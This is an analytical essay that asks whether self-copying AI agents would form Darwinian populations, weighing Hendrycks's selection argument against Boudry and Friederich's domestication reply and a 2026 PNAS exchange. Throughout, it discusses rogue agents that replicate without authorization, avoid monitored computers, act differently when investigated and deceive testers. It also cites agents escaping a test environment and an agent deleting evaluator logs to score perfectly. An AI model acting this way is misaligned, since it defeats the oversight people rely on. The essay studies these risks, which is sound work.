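# Self-copying AI agents as Darwinian populations: paradigm and marginal cases

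## What makes a population Darwinian, and what a self-copying AI agent consists of

A Darwinian population is a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection because its members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how much they reproduce. Finches and bacteria form such populations. Biologists and philosophers argue over less obvious candidates, such as the cells of one body, the genes in a genome or the songs on a music chart.

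AI agents are a recent addition to the list. An AI agent is a program built around a trained model that carries out tasks on a computer by, for example, reading files, running commands and sending messages. Because programs can copy software, an agent could copy itself. Some writers on AI safety worry about agents doing this outside human control, and argue that natural selection would favour the ones disposed to survive and spread. Whether selection could have that effect depends a good deal on what kind of population the agents would form.

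### Lewontin's three conditions

The standard recipe for evolution by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin:

1. Members of the population differ in their traits (variation).
2. Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals (heredity).
3. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differences in fitness).

Lewontin's 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), explains why that is too strong. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, the population gets taller even if height makes no difference to reproductive success in the next generation. Lewontin's later wording, the one above, requires traits to be heritable, but not fitness. It doesn't mention genes, and it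 doesn't require random variation or a struggle for existence. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter by Godfrey-Smith, points out that a population can change whenever some members do better than others, whether or not they struggle with each other.

That generality is why people reach for the recipe when they think about things other than organisms. It is also why the recipe promises so little. Take a population with two large members and two small ones, all asexual. The large ones leave three offspring between them, two large and one small. The small ones leave a single small offspring. All three conditions hold: there is variation, offspring mostly take after their parents, and large individuals out-reproduce small ones. Yet the next generation has two large members and two small ones, exactly as before. (The textbook chapter has a case of this shape, which Godfrey-Smith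 adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon.)

The Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping from evolutionary theory, shows where the change went:

change in average Z = Cov(Z, W) + E_W(ΔZ)

Here Z is the trait and W is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance term captures selection, or whether individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. The last term captures inheritance by measuring how far offspring differ from their own parents on average, with more weight on parents who have more offspring. If large is scored as 2 and small as 1, selection contributes +0.25 and inheritance contributes −0.25, so the two cancel. Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore does not guarantee any change, let alone the evolution of an eye or an immune system.

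The recipe also misses cases it should cover. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, two types of organism, A and B, both reproduce by splitting into two exact copies, but A splits after one day and B after two. Every individual has two offspring, so individuals don't differ in fitness as the third condition defines it. But A multiplies by 2 each day and B by about 1.41, so A takes over the population.

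### Paradigm, minimal and marginal cases

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2009) takes a different approach from amending the list further. As O'Connor (2012) explains in a review of the book, Godfrey-Smith argues that summaries like Lewontin's have two conflicting aims. They should cover every genuine case of natural selection, and they should also describe a mechanism simple enough that a reader can see why it works. The aims conflict because a summary that covers every case becomes too complicated to explain the mechanism.

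Godfrey-Smith grades populations. A minimal Darwinian population meets the basic conditions, perhaps only weakly. A paradigm population also has the features that let selection build complex adaptations, such as organs and behaviours that look designed. Marginal cases meet the conditions in part, or come close to meeting them. He deliberately draws no sharp lines between these grades.

He shows how far a population lies from the paradigm by placing it in an imaginary space whose dimensions are the features that matter. Readers can think of each feature as a score between 0 and 1, with paradigm populations near the corner where every score is 1. Low scores on different main dimensions stall selection in different ways.

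The most familiar parameter is fidelity of heredity (H), or how closely offspring resemble their parents. If the resemblance is too loose, copying errors destroy an adaptation faster than selection can improve it, which biologists call error catastrophe. Perfect fidelity is not ideal either, because nothing new would ever appear. Continuity (C) matters because complex traits evolve in small steps. If a slight change in an individual's makeup can change its success by any amount, the population cannot improve gradually and gets stuck with the traits it already has.

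Dependence on intrinsic character (S) is the dimension that Godfrey-Smith did most to introduce. His standard illustration is a pair of near-identical individuals, one of whom dies in a lightning strike while the other raises a large family. No intrinsic difference between them explains the difference in reproduction. Location is a more instructive case. Possums live in different places, give birth near where they were born, and do better in some places than in others, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Location will evolve, in the sense that more of the population will come to live in the good areas, but not much else can happen after that, because changes in location do not build new structures such as organs.

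These dimensions can be used only if someone can pick out the individuals and say which is whose parent, which is often hard. Hundreds of quaking aspen trunks may grow from one shared root system, and they could be counted as hundreds of trees or as one. When a buffalo herd grows and then splits, it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have. Godfrey-Smith notes that if only the buffalo count, it is hard to see why the same reasoning should not apply to people, which would mean that only cells reproduce. For things made of parts that can themselves reproduce, he adds three dimensions: the bottleneck between generations (B), the separation of reproductive parts from the rest (G, for germ and soma) and the integration of the whole (I).

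| Dimension | What it measures | A case that scores high | A case that scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | How closely offspring resemble their parents | Genes, which cells copy almost without error | The first replicating molecules, before accurate copying existed |
| Abundance of variation (V) | How much members of the population differ | Apple trees grown from seed, each a new genetic mixture | Red Delicious apple trees, all cuttings descended from one tree in Iowa |
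| Continuity (C) | How far small changes in makeup bring only small changes in fitness | Eyes, if each small gain in sharpness brings a small gain in success | The sickle-cell gene, where one changed DNA letter causes severe disease in people with two copies |
| Dependence on intrinsic character (S) | How far differences in reproduction come from individuals' own traits | Animals that differ in how well they fight off disease | Cells in an embryo, whose position largely settles which of them found the next generation |
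| Reproductive competition (α) | How far one individual's reproduction reduces another's | Neighbouring trees in a crowded forest | Possums on two hills with a city between them |
| Bottleneck (B) | How small a part of the parent the offspring starts from | A human, who starts as one fertilised egg | A buffalo herd that splits in half |
| Germ–soma separation (G) | How sharply the parts that found the next generation differ from the rest | A honeybee colony with one egg-laying queen | An aspen grove, where no early division sets reproductive tissue apart |
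| Integration (I) | How far the parts depend on one another and work as a unit | A human body | A buffalo herd |

### What reviewers questioned

Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* drew much comment, most of it admiring. Nearly every critic kept the framework but disputed part of it. In the fullest exchange, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) reviewed the book, and Godfrey-Smith replied to each review.

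Godfrey-Smith called his own list of dimensions "obviously incomplete", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed two additions. The first runs from material copying, where a piece of the parent becomes the offspring, to formal copying, where the parent passes on only its pattern. The second runs from making more of oneself to merely lasting longer. Both dimensions fit software at least as well as living things.

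Measurement is a bigger difficulty. An organism's offspring may inherit some traits faithfully and others hardly at all, so it is unclear what single number its H should be. Godfrey-Smith responded that perhaps one can score only high, intermediate and low, or only high and low, and that the space is a "heuristic device" in any case. O'Connor doubts that rougher scores solve the problem. She imagines one population in which small changes have moderately smooth effects throughout, and another in which half of all changes have no effect and the other half have wild effects. If these effects were averaged, the two populations could get the same C, although they would evolve quite differently, and it is not obvious which should score high on a coarser scale. Using more numbers would fix this, but the space would lose the simplicity that made it useful.

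Two reviewers of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* describe the bottleneck dimension differently. Brigandt explains it as the narrowing between a parent and its offspring's starting point, and only his reading fits the examples. Burian (2010) writes of genetic bottlenecks that affect the population, which could equally describe a species reduced to a few survivors.

Reproductive competition has an uncertain place on the list. Lewontin's recipe works without it, and so does the example above of faster and slower splitters, which could each have unlimited room. Matthewson, in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), still defends competition as a core attribute of paradigm cases. The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that α addresses a real question, what makes scattered individuals one population, but he thinks a single number cannot answer it. A forest tree competes with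 its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, but two trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other. He regards α as a placeholder for a more complicated account of networks.

Sterelny also objects to S. A beaver's dam is not an intrinsic feature of the beaver, yet beavers with better dams did better, and selection evidently built up dam-making over many generations. He would distinguish relations that happen to an animal, like living under a storm track, from relations that it makes and maintains. Godfrey-Smith partly concedes the point, granting that a bird's courtship display may not be an intrinsic trait if each move depends on a cue from the partner. He says biologists should then explain the display as the joint product of two traits, one in each sex.

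The broadest objection concerns what a marginal score implies. Acacia trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the trees. The partnership looks as well adapted as any organ, but it does not reproduce as a unit, since trees produce trees and ants produce ants. Sterelny concludes that complex adaptation can appear where no paradigm population exists. Godfrey-Smith replies that the partnership comes from two good Darwinian populations that evolved in response to each other. That seems right for ants and acacias, but it also means that a combined system can be a poor Darwinian individual and still have been shaped by selection on its parts, so the parts need to be examined too.

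In the same exchange, Godfrey-Smith rejected the evolutionary biologist David Queller's reading of him, on which anything that relies on outside machinery to reproduce is less Darwinian for that reason. HIV cannot copy itself without a host cell, yet it is a paradigm case of something that evolves. Such reproducers do have a kind of fragility, because their evolution depends on the machinery staying available.

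### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is less obviously a single unit than an animal is. It is more like an assembly of parts, which can be on different machines with different owners.

The central part of a self-copying AI agent is its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to input. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill a 140-gigabyte file. The weights do nothing until a computer loads them and runs text through them. Ordinary use does not change them, so one set can serve thousands of conversations at once.

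Conventional software around the model feeds it text, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Engineers often call this software the scaffolding. The name can be confused with Godfrey-Smith's term "scaffolded reproducer", which means something that outside machinery copies, as a cell copies a virus.

The agent also has a runtime state, which is everything it holds beyond its weights while it runs. This includes the instructions that tell the model its role and task. These instructions are part of the context, which is all the text the model is currently working from, including the exchange so far and the output of commands. Context is limited in size and normally disappears when the run ends, so many agents also write notes to files and read them back later. The runtime state also includes credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which let the agent use accounts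 and services.

All of this needs at least one host, a computer with enough memory and processing power, plus electricity and a network connection. Often the software and notes are on a modest machine that sends every request to a model on a company's servers, so the agent never has a copy of the model's weights.

### What "copying itself" can mean

Model weights can be copied exactly, and a checksum can confirm that every bit matches. A developer can also deliberately change them by storing the numbers at lower precision to save space, or by training the model further before passing it on. Training a new model to imitate the old one's answers transfers behaviour but none of the original weights. When an agent calls a remote model, no weights need to be transferred because the new copy calls the same model.

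The surrounding software is easier to copy. An agent can duplicate the files, download them again from a public site or have the model write a replacement. Instructions and notes are text, so an agent may pass them on word for word, summarise them or write new ones. It can also save its context and load it into the new agent, which then continues from the middle of the old one's work, or it can leave the context behind. Copying an access key duplicates the key but not the account behind it, so two agents with the same key draw on the same balance, and cancelling the key locks out both. An agent can't copy a computer, so it has to find another one or share the one it has.

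Copying an agent can count as reproduction even though only a pattern passes from parent to copy. Dennett presented Godfrey-Smith with a case in which a laboratory reads a couple's genomes into a computer, mixes them there as sex would have, and builds new DNA for a child from the result. The two disagreed about whether inheritance is fundamentally a transfer of information, but Godfrey-Smith agreed that the child is the couple's offspring. In his view, what matters is that structure in the parent leads to the re-creation of similar structure in a new individual.

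Godfrey-Smith's rough test for reproduction is whether particular existing individuals play the main causal role in producing a new individual of the same broad kind. An agent that installs its weights and software on a second computer and starts them running passes fairly easily. When a company launches a thousand agents from one stored file, the result may look identical, but no running agent caused it, and it is unclear what the parent would be. An agent that writes an accounting program has not reproduced, because the program is not the same kind of thing as the agent.

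If an agent starts ten more processes that share its notes and credentials and divide its work, it may have produced ten offspring, or it may be one agent that has grown, as an aspen does when it puts up new trunks. Biologists have debated the same question about plants for decades. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended asexually from one seed are a single scattered individual, in effect a large tree without a trunk.

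The scores depend on which unit is counted. Queller wanted to treat genes as Darwinian individuals, and he made them countable by reducing them to single DNA letters. Godfrey-Smith pointed out that a population of letters has only four types of member, so C means little, and that a letter's success depends mostly on the letters around it, so S falls. Larger genes score better but have no clear boundaries. A similar choice arises for AI agents. One could count weight files, running processes, or whole bundles of weights, software and notes, and the same events would give different numbers of births and different degrees of resemblance between parent and offspring.

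### When a population is rogue

A rogue population consists of AI agents that run and copy themselves without the authorization of any responsible human. A company's million agents are a large population, but they aren't rogue, because people there decide how many run and can stop them. A single agent that escapes onto a stranger's server and stays there is rogue, but it isn't a population. Traditional computer worms also copy themselves without permission, but they aren't AI agents because they contain no trained model.

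Some cases are hard to classify. If a thief steals weights and runs them on rented servers, choosing each copy himself, a human is still in charge, though not one others would have chosen. If he starts the agents copying themselves and then stops controlling them, nobody has authorized the later copies in any useful sense, and the population has become rogue even though the agents themselves haven't changed.

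The definition also doesn't specify the agents' goals. An agent instructed to keep a website online might copy itself to an unmonitored machine because its server is due to shut down, and its copies might later do the same. They would form a rogue population, even though each might still be trying to keep a website online.

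## The argument that selection will favour replication-seeking AI, and who controls the copying

The best-known case for expecting AI systems to evolve undesirable goals comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) infers the goals that AI agents will have from differences in their copying success, which can be called a selection argument. His subject is AI development as a whole, including systems that companies build, sell and copy on purpose, and escaped agents are only a small part of it.

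### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI

The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, with no motivation to cooperate with humans.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by applying Lewontin's conditions. AI agents will vary, because companies will adapt them to different jobs and give them different goals and rules. Features will carry over, because firms with weaker designs copy stronger ones. Some designs will spread and others will disappear. Hendrycks adds that what matters is the number of generations, not years. If AIs come to copy and edit their own code, several generations could pass in a few minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime.

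All of this is easy to accept, but it establishes little. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions without changing, as the example of the large and small individuals showed. The conditions also don't determine the direction of any change, since a process that favours cheap or polite agents meets them as well as one that favours selfish agents.

The second premise takes the argument from "selection occurs" to "selection produces selfishness". Hendrycks defends it partly with a story that he calls hypothetical and far from certain. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so over many tasks it will tend to do better, and rivals must adopt something like it or lose business. He reasons the same way about agents that deceive people and gather power. He also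 considers how evolution produces altruism. Animals help relatives who share their genes, and others who return the favour or reward a good reputation. He argues that these mechanisms might well fail to make AIs treat humans kindly.

He also answers the objection that nobody knows how future AIs will work. He writes that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity, and worked out the theory of evolution before they knew about DNA. The DNA comparison is more relevant, but the early evolutionists studied plants and animals, which are close to the paradigm corner of Godfrey-Smith's space. Their results apply to AI only if AI populations are also near that corner.

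The story about the law supports a conclusion about rule-breaking better than one about copying. In it, an agent spreads because a company finds it useful, and the agent need not care whether it spreads. A replication-seeking goal is narrower, since it is a disposition to pursue one's own copying or survival, whatever else one was built to do. Hendrycks argues separately that agents will develop self-preservation because they can't achieve their goals if they stop functioning. AI researchers call this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence, the idea that staying intact and gathering resources are useful means to almost any end. It doesn't require a population or a history of copying, so it would apply even to a single new agent. Both arguments may be sound, but evidence that agents protect themselves in order to finish a task supports instrumental convergence and isn't evidence of selection.

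### Dogs, breeders and the control of copying

The most detailed reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. They accept that AI systems might satisfy Lewontin's minimal conditions, and use Godfrey-Smith's framework to ask how Darwinian the process would be beyond that. They give most computer viruses as an example of a marginal case, since some viruses spread more than others but nothing supplies new variants.

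They see several reasons to expect AI development to be marginal as well. It is unclear whether new variants would come from copying errors or from designers. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas evolution would adjust it in small steps. Developers also borrow features from unrelated systems, so traits pass between lineages. The reason they stress most is that intelligent agents direct the process. An engineer has some idea of what a change will do before making it, and in their view a process becomes less paradigmatically Darwinian the more foresight steers it.

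Boudry and Friederich's second argument concerns domestication. An article from Human Progress uses the example of dogs. Breeders select hard against aggression towards people, and a dog that attacks someone is likely to be put down or kept from breeding. Pit bulls and rottweilers are partial exceptions, because breeders wanted them to be aggressive towards other animals. A tournament that only the "fittest" survive can therefore produce docile animals, if the people running it reward docility. Boudry and Friederich think the same could hold for AI. They add that one could still call a placid dog's genes "selfish", in the technical sense that those genes have traits that get them copied, but that this implies nothing about the dog's temperament.

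These two arguments are less closely connected than they seem. Dogs are not a marginal Darwinian population. Puppies resemble their parents (high H), dogs vary a great deal (high V), and a dog's chance of breeding depends heavily on its own traits (high S). Breeders change which traits help a dog to breed. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular version of the paper, Boudry (2025) writes that the crucial question about a superintelligent computer is whether it evolved through natural selection. The example of dogs suggests that a better question is who or what did the selecting.

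Human Progress defines domestication as human control over reproduction. Animals that escape and regain their autonomy are feral, and house cats, most of which roam about, are only partly domesticated. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) object that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control covers, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Their objection matters for the history of dogs but not for the argument about AI, which depends only on whether humans control reproduction, whatever that control is called.

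But control over copying gives less protection than the comparison suggests. Breeders get what they select for, which may differ from what they want. If customers reward agents for results and seldom see how the agents got them, agents willing to cut corners could spread even though people made every decision to copy them. Boudry and Friederich reply that market competition is still not blind selection, and they cite nuclear energy and aviation as earlier risky technologies that developed under commercial pressure. But a plane crash is hard to miss, whereas the agent in Hendrycks's story does well because nobody catches it. His point about rule-breaking therefore still partly holds under domestication. The step to replication-seeking goals does not hold, since customers have no reason to prefer an agent that wants to be copied.

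Boudry and Friederich concede most of Hendrycks's case about rogue populations. They write that if superintelligent AIs went feral and reproduced without human supervision, they could pose a grave danger and would resist reprogramming and shutdown. A rogue population is feral by definition, so the domestication argument offers no reassurance about it. Domestication would still affect how such a population began. A runaway dog keeps the traits it was bred for, and the first rogue agents would likewise start with whatever goals their training and instructions had given them. Selection would have to change those goals afterwards, and how fast it could do so depends on the population's scores.

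Boudry and Friederich say that designed leaps weaken the Darwinian process even when self-improving AIs do the designing. If that is right, a feral population of agents might escape natural selection by acting as its own breeder, with each agent deciding how its copies should differ from itself. These agents would have foresight, as human breeders do, but no outsider would be removing the dangerous ones, so the outcome would depend on what the agents were aiming for when they changed themselves.

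### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took a more alarmed view in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They define evolvable AI as AI systems whose parts, ways of learning and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domestication and going feral. He credits the three with good examples of breeding already under way. Engineers now run repeated cycles of variation and selection on whole AI models and on the instructions that models receive, and they set the benchmarks at each stage.

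According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of several institutions behind the paper, the authors expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a useful mutation. The three therefore want humans to keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Szathmáry warned that the alternative might be a new major transition in evolution, a change on the scale of the origin of many-celled life. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in almost four billion years.

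Boudry and Friederich think design and acquired traits make AI evolution less Darwinian, while Müller and colleagues think they make it more dangerous. Both could be right, because a process can be fast and harmful even if selection contributes little to it. But the more of an agent's behaviour comes from deliberate redesign, the less anyone can infer about its goals from which agents left the most copies.

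Boudry answered in a mid-2026 letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how near it was. They defended their position in July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responded to that reply.

Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how well a breeder can judge a complicated AI. Müller and colleagues say that evaluation will have to be "phenotypic", meaning based on behaviour, because nobody can read the systems' inner workings. Tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues also expect a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. Boudry replies that dog breeders worked from visible traits for thousands of years without knowing genetics. That is true, but it doesn't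 address rare failures. A dangerous dog usually bites one person at a time, whereas a company could copy an agent many thousands of times before the conditions that make it misbehave first arise, and then every copy might misbehave together.

Another dispute is about deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to expand its abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry counters that deception in biology depends on a feedback loop. A moth with misleading wing markings understands nothing, but its genes spread when the markings fool a bird. He says a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone, so it shows only the appearance of deception. This goes too far, because developers decide which models to release partly by testing them, and a model that misled its testers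 could end up with more copies than one that didn't. That feedback loop would be weak, and it would operate while humans fully controlled the copying.

Boudry draws a similar line between two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature has lasting drives tied to its own preservation. A digital system, in his view, has narrow targets set by other people, and a language model that nobody prompts will stay idle indefinitely. A commenter on his essay objected that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident counts against the claim that such systems only wait for prompts, but it is not evidence of selection, because the agents' abilities and habits came from training rather than from generations of competitive copying.

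Müller and colleagues cite experiments to show that the threat is close. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly prompted to. In another, they copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but they take it as a sign that AI systems could move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. That is reasonable, but the experiments don't show what selection would do to the agents' goals after the move.

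Some of the exchange is about policy. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protective measures. Boudry thinks the principle has a poor record, citing opposition to nuclear power and to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is useful, but that regulators can't act on it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The distinction can be hard to apply. For example, a cat's owner may choose its food and vet but have no say in who fathers its kittens. Similarly, a company might control which models it trains but lose track of the agents that run on them.

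Neither side says how much selection it would take to change the agents' goals. Boudry writes of "millions of rounds" before evolution in the wild might produce agents with drives of their own. Hendrycks expects AIs to get through that many generations easily. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on what the agents are like when selection begins, and on whether anything else is changing them in the meantime.

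### Agents that direct their own adaptation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, draft dated November 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models part of this question mathematically. It compares how quickly a population adapts through selection alone, through selection with inherited learning, and through both combined with a deliberate search for improvements.

Individuals in the model reproduce asexually. In each generation, every individual takes either action *a* or action *b*, and the environment is in one of two states, which is the same for everyone. In state α, which occurs with probability *p*, those who chose *a* leave *m* offspring each and the others leave none. In the other state, β, the reverse happens. A lineage's inherited behaviour is a single number, *f*, the probability that a member chooses *a*. A large lineage therefore multiplies by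 *mf* in state α and by *m*(1 − *f*) in state β, and its expected logarithmic growth is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is greatest when *f* = *p*. If state α occurs 60 per cent of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 60 per cent of its members choosing *a*. A lineage whose members all chose *a* would do well until the first time state β came up, and then die out. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong *f* its growth regret:

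R = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

The environment then changes permanently, moving the best behaviour from *p*_old to *p*_new. A small share of the population, *q*, which Lo and Zhao call the adapted lineage, already behaves this way and continues to. The rest, the maladapted lineage, starts at *p*_old. Selection works the same way in all three versions of the model. If state α occurs, the adapted lineage's share is multiplied by *p*_new divided by the population's average *f*. If state β occurs, it is multiplied by (1 − *p*_new) divided by one minus that average. The versions differ in what happens to the maladapted lineage's behaviour.

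| Version | How the maladapted lineage's *f* changes each generation | Long-run rate at which regret shrinks | Generations to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It stays at *p*_old | 2Δ = 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning closes a fraction λ of the gap to *p*_new | −2 log(1 − λ) = 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | The agent tries *n* variants, each closing a random part of the gap up to a fraction ρ; an evaluator keeps the best, and learning closes λ of what remains | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G = 0.82 | 6.2 |

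Here Δ is the adapted lineage's initial advantage in growth, and G is the average gain from the best variant. The numbers come from 200,000 simulated histories in which *p* rose from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 was adapted at the start, λ was 0.1, ρ was 0.5 and the agent tried one variant per generation. If it tries ten, the 6.2 generations fall to 3.9. Learning beats selection in the long run only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.08 in this example.

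The Darwinian population takes more than six times as long as the Lamarckian one, although their rates are similar. Most of the difference is what Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty, the time a rare lineage needs to become common enough to matter. It grows roughly as log(1/*q*)/Δ, which comes to about 114 generations for a lineage that starts at *q* = 1/10,000. The model has no mutation, so selection alone cannot produce the right behaviour if no individual has it at the start. Learners don't have to wait for a rare lineage to spread, because they change their own behaviour.

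This supports Boudry and Friederich. When agents learn and search for what helps them reproduce, the lineages become more alike, selection has less variation to act on, and design accounts for nearly all of the improvement. But Lo and Zhao also consider agents whose evaluator favours variants close to some other value, while reproduction still depends on *p*_new. These agents reach the evaluator's target as quickly as before. More search gets them there sooner but never brings their growth regret to zero. The adapted lineage therefore keeps an advantage and eventually takes over, at a rate of twice the remaining regret. If the agents aimed for 0.5 when 0.6 was best, that rate would be about 0.04, a quarter of the Darwinian rate in the table.

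Lo and Zhao present this as selection slowly correcting a mistake by developers whose benchmarks fail to capture what they want. They cite a self-modifying agent that got a perfect score by deleting the log entries its evaluators used to catch invented tool use. In a rogue population the same result is less welcome. Suppose most of the agents are trying to keep a website online and redesign themselves to do it better. Even if they become very good at it, a lineage better suited to multiplying will still gain on them, unless the best way to run a website is also the best way to multiply. Agents that direct their own evolution would escape selection only if they all redesigned themselves to reproduce as fast as possible, which would still lead to the outcome that people fear from selection.

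The model simplifies by assuming that variants always move towards the target, that populations grow without limit, and that the adapted lineage copies itself perfectly for ever. It also tracks behaviour rather than goals, so a lineage could reach the best *f* with any goal or none. It does show that selection can decide the outcome even when it is slower than learning, provided that a better-reproducing lineage exists at the start and keeps its advantage for long enough.

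### Four claims about goals

People who say that natural selection will shape the goals of rogue AI may mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. The shares of different goals in the population will change.
2. Replication-seeking goals will become common.
3. Selection will build new and more elaborate goals of this kind.
4. A given agent has its goals because of selection.

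The proportion of agents with each goal will almost certainly change, since chance alone can change it in a small population. For selection to be the cause, agents must differ in their goals (V), copies must tend to have the same goals as the agents that made them (H), and the goals must affect how many copies an agent leaves (S). Low scores on all three are enough, so even a marginal population meets these conditions. The conditions alone do not show which goals will become more common.

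The claim that replication-seeking goals will become common is the closest to what Hendrycks predicts, but it depends on more conditions. Some agents must have such a goal at the start, as the seed penalty shows, and they must leave more copies than agents with other goals. That isn't guaranteed, because an agent that copies itself only to get its work done might do so just as often. Copies must also inherit goals, in particular, with high fidelity. Suppose that replication-seekers start as one agent in 1,000 and leave 10 per cent more copies than the others. With perfect inheritance they become the majority in about 73 generations. If 5 per cent of their copies lose the goal, they level off at 45 per cent of the population, and if 10 per cent lose it, they dwindle away. Dependence on intrinsic character matters too, because much larger differences in which computers the agents happen to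 find can easily swamp a 10 per cent advantage. Reproductive competition (α) affects what "common" means. Where there is room for everyone, agents with other goals become a smaller share of the population, but their numbers need not fall. Where computers are scarce, the replication-seekers' gains may drive the others out altogether.

Selection can build new goals only in a population close to the paradigm. An agent might start with a slight tendency to keep running. Its descendants might then store spare copies elsewhere, later avoid computers whose owners check them often, and eventually do both only when someone seems to be investigating. Selection can assemble this sequence if each step brings a small gain (C), if copying preserves earlier steps while later ones accumulate (H), and if new variants keep appearing (V). Success must also depend on these habits and not mostly on luck (S),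 and these conditions must hold over a great many generations. It helps if each new agent starts from a small part of its parent (B), because a change to that part can then affect the whole offspring. Even then, a capable agent could quickly think of the entire sequence itself, in which case planning would have produced the elaborate goal and selection would only have spread it.

Scores alone can't settle the claim that selection explains why a given agent has a replication-seeking goal, because philosophers disagree about whether selection ever explains the traits of individuals or only how common those traits are. If a company's training gave one agent the goal, and that agent left a million copies, selection may explain why there are a million of them, while each copy has the goal because its parent had it, and ultimately because of the training. The claim is more plausible if selection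 built the goal step by step, so the scores still matter, including those for everything needed to build new goals. The claim also depends on what counts as the agent, which makes germ–soma separation (G) and integration (I) relevant as well as the bottleneck. An agent whose weights come from a company and whose instructions come from another agent's notes has two ancestries, and selection may have contributed to its goal in only one of them.

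## What a copy inherits: weights, goals and heritability

Selection can spread a goal among AI agents only if copies tend to have the goals of the agents that made them. Copying the weights perfectly does not guarantee this, because two agents with identical weights can pursue different goals if their instructions or notes differ. A new copy may receive all, some or none of that material.

### Fidelity and heritability

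Copying fidelity is how much of a parent passes unchanged to its offspring. According to Boudry and Friederich, the basic process of copying DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and repair mechanisms lower the final error rate in cells like ours to at most one in ten billion per generation. Computers can do better, copying a model's weights without any errors.

Heritability is a property of a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a description of it as a measure of how predictably a trait passes from parent to offspring. If each agent has one parent, the definition is

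h² = Cov(Z, Z′) / Var(Z).

Here Z is a parent's score for some trait and Z′ is the average score of its offspring. The covariance Cov(Z, Z′) is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have offspring with more of it. The variance Var(Z) measures how much the parents differ from one another. The symbol h² stands for a single number, and the square is left over from older notation. It is the slope of the best-fitting line on a graph of offspring against parents. With a slope of 0.5, a parent ten points above average has offspring that are five points above average.

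Parents can pass on a trait almost perfectly even when its heritability is near zero. Nearly everyone inherits two legs, and most people with fewer lost one through accident or disease, so their children are still born with two. Differences in the number of legs among parents therefore predict almost nothing about their children.

If every agent in a rogue population descends from one file, all the parents have the same weights. Heritability is the covariance between parents and offspring divided by the variance among parents. Both are zero here, so the heritability of the weights is undefined, even if the copying is perfect. Selection cannot act on the weights until some agents have different ones. If the population contained two models, and each agent copied its own exactly, the heritability of the difference between them would be 1, and selection could replace one model with the other.

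### From the Price equation to the breeder's equation

The Price equation shows how much heritability matters. It adds a selection term, Cov(Z, W), to an inheritance term, E_W(ΔZ). For agents, W is a parent's number of copies relative to the population average, and ΔZ is Z′ − Z.

Breeders call the first term the selection differential. It is the average score of the parents, counting each one once for every copy it leaves, minus the plain average of the whole population. If the parents' average is 0.6 and the population's is 0.5, the differential is 0.1. Textbooks usually write it as S, but Godfrey-Smith uses that letter for dependence on intrinsic character, so it is D below.

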